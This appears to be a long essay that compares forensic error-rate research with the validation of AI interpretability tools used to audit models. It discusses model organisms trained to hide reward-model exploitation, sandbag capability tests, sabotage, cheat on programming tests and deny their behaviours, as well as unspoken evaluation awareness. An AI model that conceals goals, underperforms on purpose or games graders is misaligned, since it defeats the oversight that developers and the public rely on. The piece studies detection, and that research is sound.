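Examiners made 4,083 comparisons in which the prints came from different fingers and the latent print was good enough for an identification. They wrongly declared a match in six, a false positive rate of 0.15 percent, which Ulery and colleagues round to 0.1. False negatives were much more common: examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5 percent of comparisons, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65 percent of examiners said they were not aware of having made this mistake since their training. More experienced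 examiners were no more accurate.

Examiners miss true matches more often than they declare false ones, partly on purpose, because they regard a false match as the worse mistake. When deciding whether to release a model, it would be safer to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer problems.

How much to trust a declared match again depends on the base rate. In the study, 59 percent of the compared pairs came from the same finger, and 99.8 percent of declared matches were correct. If only one pair in a thousand had come from the same finger, about seven in ten declared matches would have been wrong at the same error rates.

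### What to do with "inconclusive"

Examiners called 455 of the 4,083 comparisons inconclusive. PCAST left these out and divided the six errors by the remaining 3,628, which gives an error rate of 0.17 percent, or one in 604. PCAST argued that a defendant usually faces fingerprint evidence only when an examiner has reached a conclusion, so jurors should hear how often conclusions are wrong.

The choice makes little difference to the fingerprint rate but a very large difference to the firearms rate. Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. In 2016, PCAST knew of only one properly designed study of these comparisons, from the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, and called for more. FBI scientists then ran a broader study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports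 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteer examiners. Each comparison was between one item of unknown origin and two that had come from a single gun.

The researchers had 2,842 usable answers for bullets from different guns. Examiners correctly ruled out the gun in 961 of these, wrongly declared a match in 20, and called the other 1,861 inconclusive. The false positive rate therefore depends almost entirely on how one counts the inconclusive answers.

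| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Bullets from different guns | Cartridge cases from different guns |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not errors | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) |
| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 1,460 of 2,835 (51%) |

Monson and colleagues use the treatment in the first row. Its weakness is that an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record. The hair examiners who rarely declared a match avoided false positives in much the same way.

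Counting every inconclusive answer as an error goes too far in the other direction. Some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to decide, and "inconclusive" is then the correct answer. Ulery and colleagues point out that there is no absolute standard for when a fingerprint contains enough information. Still, when an examiner could have ruled out an innocent suspect's gun but doesn't, the suspect loses evidence in his favor. Some laboratories forbid examiners to rule out a gun from fine marks alone, but only 7 percent of the examiners in the study worked under such a rule.

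An inconclusive answer is weak evidence that the bullets came from different guns. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 65 percent of the bullets from different guns and only 20 percent of those from the same gun. A juror who hears "inconclusive" should therefore lean slightly towards the defendant, though few would think to.

Handwriting researchers had the same dispute over a study in which examiners wrongly attributed two samples to one writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1 percent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that keeping inconclusive answers in the total in effect counts them as correct. Excluding them gives 114 of 3,166, or 3.6 percent. He also objected that the researchers had counted only "definite" wrong answers as errors, leaving out wrong answers that examiners gave as "probably". Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022),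 in *Reply to Kukucka*, replied that they treat inconclusive answers as neither right nor wrong, and that they had already published the rate he wanted among several others. They added that examiners use "probably" to convey a different strength of conclusion from "definitely".

Most of this disagreement disappears if researchers publish the full table of answers, because the rates measure different things. The rate in the first row is the chance that an examiner will wrongly implicate an innocent person's gun. The rate in the second is the chance of that error when the examiner reaches a conclusion. However, no method of calculation can correct for examiners who are more cautious in a test than at work. If they call a difficult pair inconclusive because they know they are being tested, but would have declared a match in a real case, all the rates except the one in the last row will be too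 low.

A researcher reading a model's internals can also decline to commit, by saying that the descriptions are mixed or that no theme stands out. A fair test must allow that answer, since researchers give it in practice. The results must also include how often they give it, because otherwise a team could publish a very low error rate for a method that almost never produces a definite reading.

### How much a clean record proves

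Suppose a method has a true false positive rate *p*, and researchers try it on *n* cases that lack the property. The chance that it makes no errors at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a clean record would be unlikely, so a clean record lets the researchers rule out high values. By convention, they rule out any value that would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left is the 95 percent upper bound:

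(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases with no errors | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 476 | 0.63% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A rough shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases. The first row corresponds to a fingerprint pilot in PCAST's review, in which six examiners made no errors in 14 comparisons after the researcher excluded one error as clerical. That record is compatible with a false match rate of one in five.

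The 476 comparisons come from a follow-up to the FBI study. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners looked again at some of the same pairs and made no false matches, even on four pairs that the same examiners had wrongly matched the first time. The follow-up's upper bound on the false match rate, 0.63 percent, is still nearly twice that of the original study, because the original, despite its six errors, included many more comparisons.

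When a study does contain errors, the bound is the error rate at which a study of that size would produce that many errors or fewer only 5 percent of the time. For six errors in 3,628 comparisons, it is 0.33 percent, or one in 306. PCAST wanted jurors to hear this figure because it considered underestimating the false positive rate more dangerous than overestimating it. The bound is a reasonable worst case but a poor best guess, and on its own it makes a small study look like evidence of a bad method, so researchers should report the observed error rate alongside it.

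These calculations assume that every case carries the same chance of error and that errors occur independently. In practice, errors cluster. In the firearms study, ten examiners made all 20 false matches on bullets, and three of them made 11. Monson and colleagues allowed for differences between examiners and put the false positive rate for bullets between 0.3 and 1.4 percent. Ignoring those differences would have given a narrower range of about 0.4 to 1.1 percent.

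The same arithmetic applies to one of the few published figures that resemble a false positive rate for readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for unverbalized evaluation awareness in 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, within the company. The model should have had little reason to suspect a test, but the method flagged two transcripts, or 4 percent. With so few transcripts, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 14 percent.

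Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated 4 percent as an approximate noise floor and reported that measured awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. If the true rate of false alarms were 10 percent, it would not be unusual for 8 percent of an evaluation's transcripts to be flagged. Results well above the interval are much more reliable than those just above 5 percent.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inspected the two flagged transcripts, they found that both were conversations about designing evaluations. That plausibly explains why they were flagged and identifies a kind of text that can mislead the method, but it does not justify removing the two from the count. PCAST faced a similar question over a study by the Miami-Dade police, in which examiners made 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2 percent. The researchers suspected that 35 of these were clerical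 errors, and without them the rate would fall to 0.7 percent. PCAST refused to drop them, because researchers who are allowed to excuse errors after seeing them can usually find a reason. Even if Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discarded their two transcripts, finding no errors in the other 48 would leave an upper bound of about 6 percent on the error rate.

The 4 percent rate also applies only to a procedure that flags a transcript if even one of 50 descriptions is suspicious. If errors on different tokens were independent, that rate would mean about one description in 1,200 was wrong. An auditor who sampled 500 tokens under the same rule would then flag about a third of innocent transcripts. Real errors are probably not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but an auditor who reads more of a transcript cannot assume that the published rate still holds.

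### Whether published error rates are too low

The psychologists Lyn and Ralph Haber reviewed 13 fingerprint studies and argued that the results did not apply to casework, partly because the participants were unusually skilled and nobody had shown that the test prints were as difficult as real ones. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal, *In response to Haber and Haber* (2014). The original paper had already stated that its rates "are not representative of all situations".

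People who volunteer for a test may well be better at it than those who avoid it. Most participants in the fingerprint study were volunteers, although employers had encouraged or required some to take part. Ulery and colleagues say they could not draw a random sample because no list of American fingerprint examiners exists. In their data, certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones but were not significantly more accurate, which suggests that credentials, at least, would not have skewed the error rates much.

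Participants who drop out are a more serious problem. Of the 256 firearms examiners who expressed interest in the FBI's study, 173 took part. A few examiners make most of the errors, so the measured error rate depends heavily on who stays. Three examiners made 11 of the false matches on bullets, and if they had dropped out, the false match rate for bullets would have fallen from 0.7 to about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows how many of the 83 who never started would have made as many errors.

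Skipped questions can also make the error rate look too low. Suppose researchers send out 1,000 comparisons of items from different sources and get 800 answers with eight errors, a rate of 1 percent. If the 200 skipped comparisons were the hardest, and examiners would have got 20 of them wrong, the rate for all 1,000 would be 2.8 percent. Researchers can't calculate that rate from the answers they received, but they can report how many answers are missing and how much higher the rate would be under less favourable assumptions.

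The complaint that test items are too easy applies less to the two FBI studies. Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose close lookalikes, and most participants who answered a survey agreed that the prints resembled casework. Monson and colleagues used steel-jacketed bullets, which pick up fewer marks, and guns with consecutively manufactured barrels, which can leave similar marks. They argue that their error rates may therefore be an upper bound for real cases. But difficulty does not fully explain why error rates differ between studies. The Miami-Dade pairs should have been easier than those of Ulery and colleagues, because the researchers did not search a large database for lookalikes, yet the false positive rate was much higher.

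A juror also learns little about a particular smudged print from a single average error rate. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* explores using measurements of the images to predict how difficult a comparison will be, so that researchers can estimate error rates for prints of similar difficulty. Estimating error rates by difficulty would also help with readings of model internals. A model that has written "this looks like a test" a few lines earlier is an easy case, and success on many such cases would be little evidence of accuracy on a model that has never mentioned tests.

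The examiners in both FBI studies knew they were being tested. Ulery and colleagues agree that it would be better if examiners didn't know, but note that test items are hard to slip into casework when most of the evidence is physical. Monson and colleagues add that ethics rules required informed consent. PCAST suspected that errors might be more common in real cases, where examiners often learn things about the suspect that could sway them.

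Defenders of the method reply that errors should be rarer in casework because a second examiner often checks a match. Multiplying the two examiners' error rates, as the Justice Department suggested, would turn one in 600 into one in 360,000, but this is valid only if their errors are independent, and the same difficult prints tend to mislead different examiners. Ulery and colleagues calculated that if errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the true source for 0.3 percent of same-finger pairs, whereas the study's data implied 0.85 percent.

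Interpretability teams could avoid several of these problems. A developer can require everyone who produces readings for a system card to take the test, which removes the doubt about volunteers and dropouts. Because the work is done entirely on a computer, the developer can also mix transcripts with known answers into the ordinary queue, if its researchers agree in advance. Ulery and colleagues thought that even forensic laboratories could do this if their casework were fully electronic.

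### What researchers have measured for NLAs

A laboratory can know a lot about its equipment but little about its examiners, a distinction that *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* makes for fingerprints. Research on lifting prints from surfaces and scoring image quality by computer is less relevant to whether the examiner's decision is right. An NLA's reconstruction score also describes the equipment. Researchers have trained NLAs on deliberately false descriptions and obtained scores almost as high.

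Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often an NLA's statements about its input text are true. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, such as an article about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text. The text supported about 64 percent of the claims about general themes, but only 28 percent of those about named people or things and 24 percent of those about specific details such as quotations.

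The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean records named a particular historical chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, so all three percentages are approximate.

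Even the best of these figures is low for evidence in a system card, since a reader who believed every thematic claim would be wrong about a third of the time. The figures support the researchers' advice to read for themes, and they suggest that the highly specific phrases quoted in the macro finding deserve little trust.

But those phrases are about the model's reasoning, and these percentages apply only to claims about the text the model was reading, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say. Accuracy on the text could be a poor guide to accuracy on the reasoning, in either direction. The verbalizer may describe the text fairly well and still guess at the model's motives. It could also describe the model's internal state correctly but be marked wrong because the description doesn't match the text. For example, if the text mentions only a dynasty but the model is predicting that a king will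 appear, Haiku would mark a description that mentions a king as wrong.

For evaluation awareness, the researchers used indirect evidence. They made test prompts more realistic, and separately strengthened or suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, then checked whether the share of flagged transcripts moved in the expected direction. It generally did, which is good evidence that the method picks up something real. But the share could move as expected even if the method had a high rate of false positives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

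Two authors also graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97 percent agreement with the automated grader. That shows the automated grades are close to those the authors would give, but the descriptions themselves could still be wrong. None of these experiments counted how often a person makes errors when examining a transcript's descriptions and writing a sentence about what the model was thinking. A black-box study of readings would count those errors.

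### Testing both halves of a feature label

Someone who labels an SAE feature "deception" claims both that the text involves deception when the feature is active and that the feature is active when the text involves deception. Checking the label only on passages that strongly activate the feature, like those that suggested the label, tests only the first claim, and only where it is most likely to hold.

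Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 involve deception. The feature is active on 500 passages. The researcher reads the 20 with the strongest activations, finds that all 20 involve deception, and writes down the label. The full counts are as follows.

| | Involves deception | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 200 | 300 | 500 |
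| Feature silent | 800 | 98,700 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The label is wrong for 60 percent of the passages on which the feature is active, even though it fit all of the top 20. Perhaps the feature responds to concealment in general, most strongly to lies and weakly to surprise parties and camouflaged insects. The false positive rate is still only 0.3 percent (300 in 99,000), because so few passages involve deception. The false negative rate is 80 percent, which the researcher could not have discovered by reading active passages, because all 800 missed cases are in the row for inactive passages.

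A researcher who suspects deception because the feature activates is relying on the first claim, and can test it by sampling passages from the whole range of activation strengths. If the feature stays inactive throughout a model's training and a developer is reassured by this, the developer is relying on the second claim. Testing that one requires collecting deceptive passages without using the feature to find them, then counting how often it activates on them. Without such a count, the lack of a relevant SAE activation in the case of the deleted test file is weak evidence that the model was unaware of a grader.

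A feature can pass both tests by responding reliably to every passage about lying, yet not indicate whether the model itself is lying, which is the distinction that matters most for safety. Researchers can use passages that describe deception to validate "deception" as a topic, but to validate it as a reading of the model's intentions, they need cases in which they know the model itself was deceiving someone.

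In 2021, Borowski and colleagues tested how well people understood single units in image-recognition networks. They showed participants images that strongly activated one unit, then asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Participants were right 92 percent of the time after seeing natural photographs and 82 percent after seeing synthetic images generated to excite the unit. Guessing would have given 50 percent. Synthetic images were then a leading tool for interpreting such networks, and the researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran similar tests on nine vision models and found that people understood the units of larger and newer models no better than those of an old one.

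These experiments improve on asking whether a label sounds right, because participants had to make predictions that could be wrong. But each choice was between an image that strongly activated the unit and one that barely did, so a participant with a vague idea of the unit could still score well. A stricter test of the "deception" label would give people the label alone and passages from all four cells of the table, including weak activations and lies that the feature misses. It would also have to be large. To show with 95 percent confidence that the feature misses fewer than 1 percent of deceptive passages, a developer would need at least 299 of them, with the feature active on every one.

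## Tests with known answers

Ulery and colleagues could count fingerprint examiners' errors because they knew which finger had made each print. Researchers have no record of what a model believes or wants, so they have to create cases in which they know the answer. They train a model to have a secret and then ask someone else to find it.

In an auditing game, one team creates a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately implanted hidden behavior. A second team, which does not know what the behavior is, investigates the model and reports what it found. Someone then checks the report against the first team's records.

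The first team knows how it trained the model and can measure how the model behaves, but it can't be sure what happens inside the model. So a game is a better test of the claim that a model exploits its graders' biases than of the claim that it was thinking about its graders when it wrote a particular line.

### A model with a hidden motive

Several later studies reuse a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The target model's hidden motive was to please reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a version of this target, describe how it acquired the motive. It first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford University paper listing 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but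 others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

To win the game, investigators must find the motive behind a model's behavior. Noticing that it puts chocolate in every recipe identifies only a symptom. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried this without knowing the answer, and three succeeded. Anthropic has since explained that interpretability tools helped in its earlier experiments by leading investigators back to the training data responsible. A team that finds a document describing the motive has investigated well, but it hasn't shown that it can read a motive from activations.

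Three wins in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent, and the teams all examined the same model. The game included no models without a hidden behavior, so it tested whether teams could detect one but not how often they would "find" one that wasn't there.

Human investigators are expensive, and each can play a game only once because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could win using an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that SAEs might be a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text.

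They therefore trained an NLA on generic text only and ran the game again, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. In a typical win, the investigator got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

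That is a large improvement, although the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The NLA also may not have read the motive from the activations. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the target, which had trained on the invented documents, so the phrase about known biases might have come from the verbalizer's own weights. That possibility isn't a problem for an auditor who only wants to discover the secret, since the target learned from the same documents, but it is a serious one for a claim about what the target's activations represented at a particular word.

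The game had only one target, a model with the hidden motive that the researchers made from Claude Haiku 3.5. Running the same agents on an ordinary copy of Claude Haiku 3.5 would show how often the agents report such a motive in a model that lacks it.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

AuditBench extends the game to many targets. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, including constant flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They implanted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. They trained some versions on sample conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.

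Many of these models admitted their implanted behaviors when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the model to imitate evasive answers. The other, KTO, also used the model's earlier admissions as examples of what to avoid, and the resulting models admitted their behaviors less often. The researchers combined 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them, which produced 56 models.

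An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did all the investigating. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every target with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent, and none of them used the target model's internals. They made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message, or start its reply with chosen words. A helper model supplied many varied prompts. Without the helper, the three techniques were no better than chat.

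Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on target models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by nearly four points on models with KTO training.

SAEs gave little benefit overall but did well on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. However, the researchers had tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, so the tools may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

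An investigator can also fail to understand the right clue from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE identified features for the format of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating, a failure that testing the tool alone would not have revealed.

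AuditBench has no clean models either, and its scoring does not penalize false alarms if the agent also finds the right answer. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses still gets full credit if the tenth is right, so it could gain by listing common suspicions about every model. The results for one tool suggest that false alarms would be a problem. The tool adds a direction to the target's activations that is supposed to make the target more honest, but targets often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The agents pursued these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22 percent. On a clean model, the same confessions could have led the agents to report a secret that did not exist.

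### Games with clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models, and its human investigators did badly. A sandbagging model conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test for a dangerous ability. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team of three or four people had 160 hours of working time to identify those two. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from activations.

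The rules ensured that the known answers were correct. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points better on some test when the prompt contained a secret password, which showed that it had an ability it wasn't using without the password. A clean model had to score within five points of the original on every test, but it could have suspicious habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

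The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three clean models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the clean models' odd habits, and the investigators found it hard to tell which results to trust. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

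By the usual 5 percent convention, three false alarms out of three rule out a false positive rate below 37 percent on decoys like these. Ordinary clean models would probably cause fewer false alarms, since the first team designed its decoys to mislead. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate error rates. Even so, if the test had included no clean models, an auditing method that flagged every model could have looked good.

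A later test went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an AI agent to examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two clean models. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither clean model. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and two clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A method that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

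### How much depends on the way a secret was implanted

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51 percent on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. Part of the gap could be because some models showed their behavior more strongly, making it easier to notice. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference in strength.

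The researchers used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They implanted each quirk in small models using seven methods and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. An AI investigator that had not been told the quirk then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's answers.

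The investigator's accuracy still varied widely, averaging 41 percent across these models. The researchers then passed the quirks to new models through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Accuracy on the new models fell to 16 percent, even though they showed the quirks about as often as the models they had learned from. One possible reason is that the original training examples, which the new models never saw, were written in an unnatural style that left a detectable mark.

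Blending the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training may be the most realistic method. Accuracy on models made this way averaged only 11 percent.

Results from easy model organisms can't be adjusted down by a fixed amount, because the pattern was too irregular. The easiest training method for one quirk was often not the easiest for another, and changing the underlying model sometimes changed the order. Earlier work had suggested that mixing in unrelated training data reliably makes a secret harder to read, but in eight comparisons using activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

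The strongest results also generally required a copy of the model from before it acquired the quirk, so that the tool could analyze the difference between the two. A developer investigating a habit that emerged gradually may have no such copy. The models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the results may not carry over to large models with dangerous behaviors. But the study gives good reason to distrust any success rate based on only one way of implanting a secret.

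### Behaviors that nobody implanted

Researchers implant secrets because they need to know the answer. For some natural behaviors, they can find the answer by experiment. If a model makes a strange mistake, they can change one thing in the prompt, run it again many times and see whether the mistake goes away. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this process and used it to test whether interpretability tools help to explain what models do. They call the system CHIVE, and it works in four steps:

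1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of the answers to a prompt. It also writes a yes/no question for recognising the behavior.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 of them. After each edit the target answers 30 more times, and another model applies the yes/no question to every answer.
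4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weak cases are dropped.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called *randomNum(max, min)*, and it gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 answers when the agent renamed them *a* and *b* and left the arithmetic unchanged.

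The researchers turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if the change was 15 points or less, and discarded the cases in between. The false claims were difficult because the agent had selected each of those edits as promising enough to try. The researchers also removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true.

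Another AI model, the predictor, then read a transcript and a claim and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. It did this with the transcript alone, and again with up to five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The score below is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
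|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model. The researchers tried more queries, more token positions and better prompts, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the settings, but none of this helped. All four authors had worked on activation oracles or NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

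Because CHIVE includes false claims, it also shows what kind of errors a tool causes. With the transcript alone, Opus 4.8 accepted 26 percent of false claims and rejected 27 percent of true ones. With the NLA, it accepted 19 percent of false claims and rejected 37 percent of true ones. The NLA's descriptions made Opus 4.8 more likely to reject claims, but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

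The main problem seems to be that NLA descriptions mention things without connecting them. Karvonen and colleagues looked for descriptions stating that the edited part of the prompt caused the behavior, and found them for three of 479 true claims.

A reader who fills in the missing connection can easily get it wrong. When a user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, it looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions suggested examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor's explanation was that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. A human reader might well have made the same mistake. The third step of the macro finding, which goes from a thought about graders to the reason the model wrote the line, has the same weakness.

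### What CHIVE leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the usual defence of NLAs, which is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. They described the odd behaviors from four case studies in the NLA paper to two older Claude models, left out the causes, and asked the models to guess them. The cause that the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time in every case. This weakens the defence, although the team knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have given hints without meaning to. An NLA could still be useful for flagging odd transcripts among thousands.

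The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues set this limit because changing the prompt would have been the same as running the experiment and looking up the answer, and changing the activations would have been nearly the same. The test therefore does not cover methods such as suppressing a representation and watching what the model does. It is also unclear how high a perfect tool could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

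Predicting the effect of an edit is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. The task is a proxy for questions that are harder to check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behavior. The researchers argue that failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones.

That argument is reasonable, but CHIVE may underrate the tools for some of the readings that matter most. An implanted secret is often easy to spot because the idea appears nowhere in the prompt. An auditor searching for a secret word can look for a concept that is active for no visible reason, and a hidden thought about a grader might stand out in the same way. In CHIVE, the causes are in the prompt, where the predictor can already see them.

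CHIVE is strong evidence against trusting these tools to show *why* a model did something, but much weaker evidence about whether they can show that an idea was present. A developer who relies on a reading for either purpose should say which, and should have tested the tools for it.

### A fair test set

A fair test needs many more clean models than any of these games used. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method flags fewer than one clean model in 20, investigators would have to examine 59 of them without a false alarm. The sandbagging game allowed about 32 hours per model in its first phase, and at that pace the work would take one person roughly a year. AI agents could do it far more cheaply, but their error rate would not apply to a person who reads the same output and draws a different conclusion.

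For readings of single transcripts, each transcript can be a test item, so a large test takes much less work. The transcripts should still come from several models, because a tool that misreads something peculiar to one model may repeat the mistake throughout that model's transcripts.

The clean cases should include some that closely resemble the real thing. For the macro finding, a good example would be a script that actually avoids macros and contains the same line, *No_macro_used=True*. If the verbalizer still produced phrases about tricks and cheating, they would be poor evidence of a motive. Other examples could include models that fail a test because they lack the ability and conversations in which people discuss graders for ordinary reasons.

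The guilty cases should contain secrets implanted in several ways, including by distillation, and the secrets should be similarly strong in the versions being compared. Evaluators should report results for each method separately, because an average could hide complete failure on the most realistic ones. The test should also include natural behaviors with measured causes. These are cheap to collect. One CHIVE run produced at least 1,700 verified investigations for about $3,300 in Claude fees.

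Someone other than the developer should hold the answers, both to provide the independence that PCAST wanted and to keep the answers secret. Once answers are public, toolmakers can tune their tools to them, and AI investigators may learn them in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had not learned about the original auditing game in training. Newer models may have, and AuditBench's models and training data are public too. A test set meant to last needs a private portion, and its keeper has to replace cases as they leak.

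The same third party should decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. In the NLA game, the researchers who built the tool also wrote the marking rules. They extended an earlier scheme, which had undervalued evidence from a model's internals, to give that evidence more credit, then adjusted it until it agreed with two authors' own marks on 22 reports. The extra credit was reasonable, but it favoured the kind of evidence their tool produces, and an outside marker would have removed any doubt about it.

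## Keeping the reader blind to the expected answer

Investigators in an auditing game do not know what secret they are looking for. In ordinary work, someone inspecting a model's internals usually has an answer in mind, and that can change what they see. The FBI's fingerprint laboratory made this kind of mistake when it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

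### How the FBI matched the wrong man

Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it abroad for help. An FBI examiner marked seven features on it, places where a ridge ended or split in two, and a computer searched millions of prints for similar arrangements. It returned 20 candidates, including Mayfield. The man who had left the print, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the database, but up to ten features on Mayfield's finger were arranged almost the same way as on Daoud's.

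*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, found that the resemblance between the prints misled the examiners, who then made it look stronger than it was. After seeing Mayfield's print, the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven features he had originally marked to fit it better. Prints from Daoud, the actual source, later showed that the examiner's original reading of four of those five had been correct. The examiner also marked five new features that Daoud's finger does not have. The investigators found little or nothing in the crime-scene print to support them and concluded that Mayfield's print had suggested them. These additions raised the number of points of agreement from 10 to 15.

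The examiners also relied on pore-sized marks that agreed with Mayfield's print and dismissed others that did not. When one whole section of the crime-scene print looked nothing like Mayfield's finger, they decided it came from a separate touch, possibly by someone else, and no FBI rule forbade any of this.

A second examiner verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it, and a unit chief agreed. Verifiers almost never dissented. The unit chief had never had to settle a disagreement since taking the post in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

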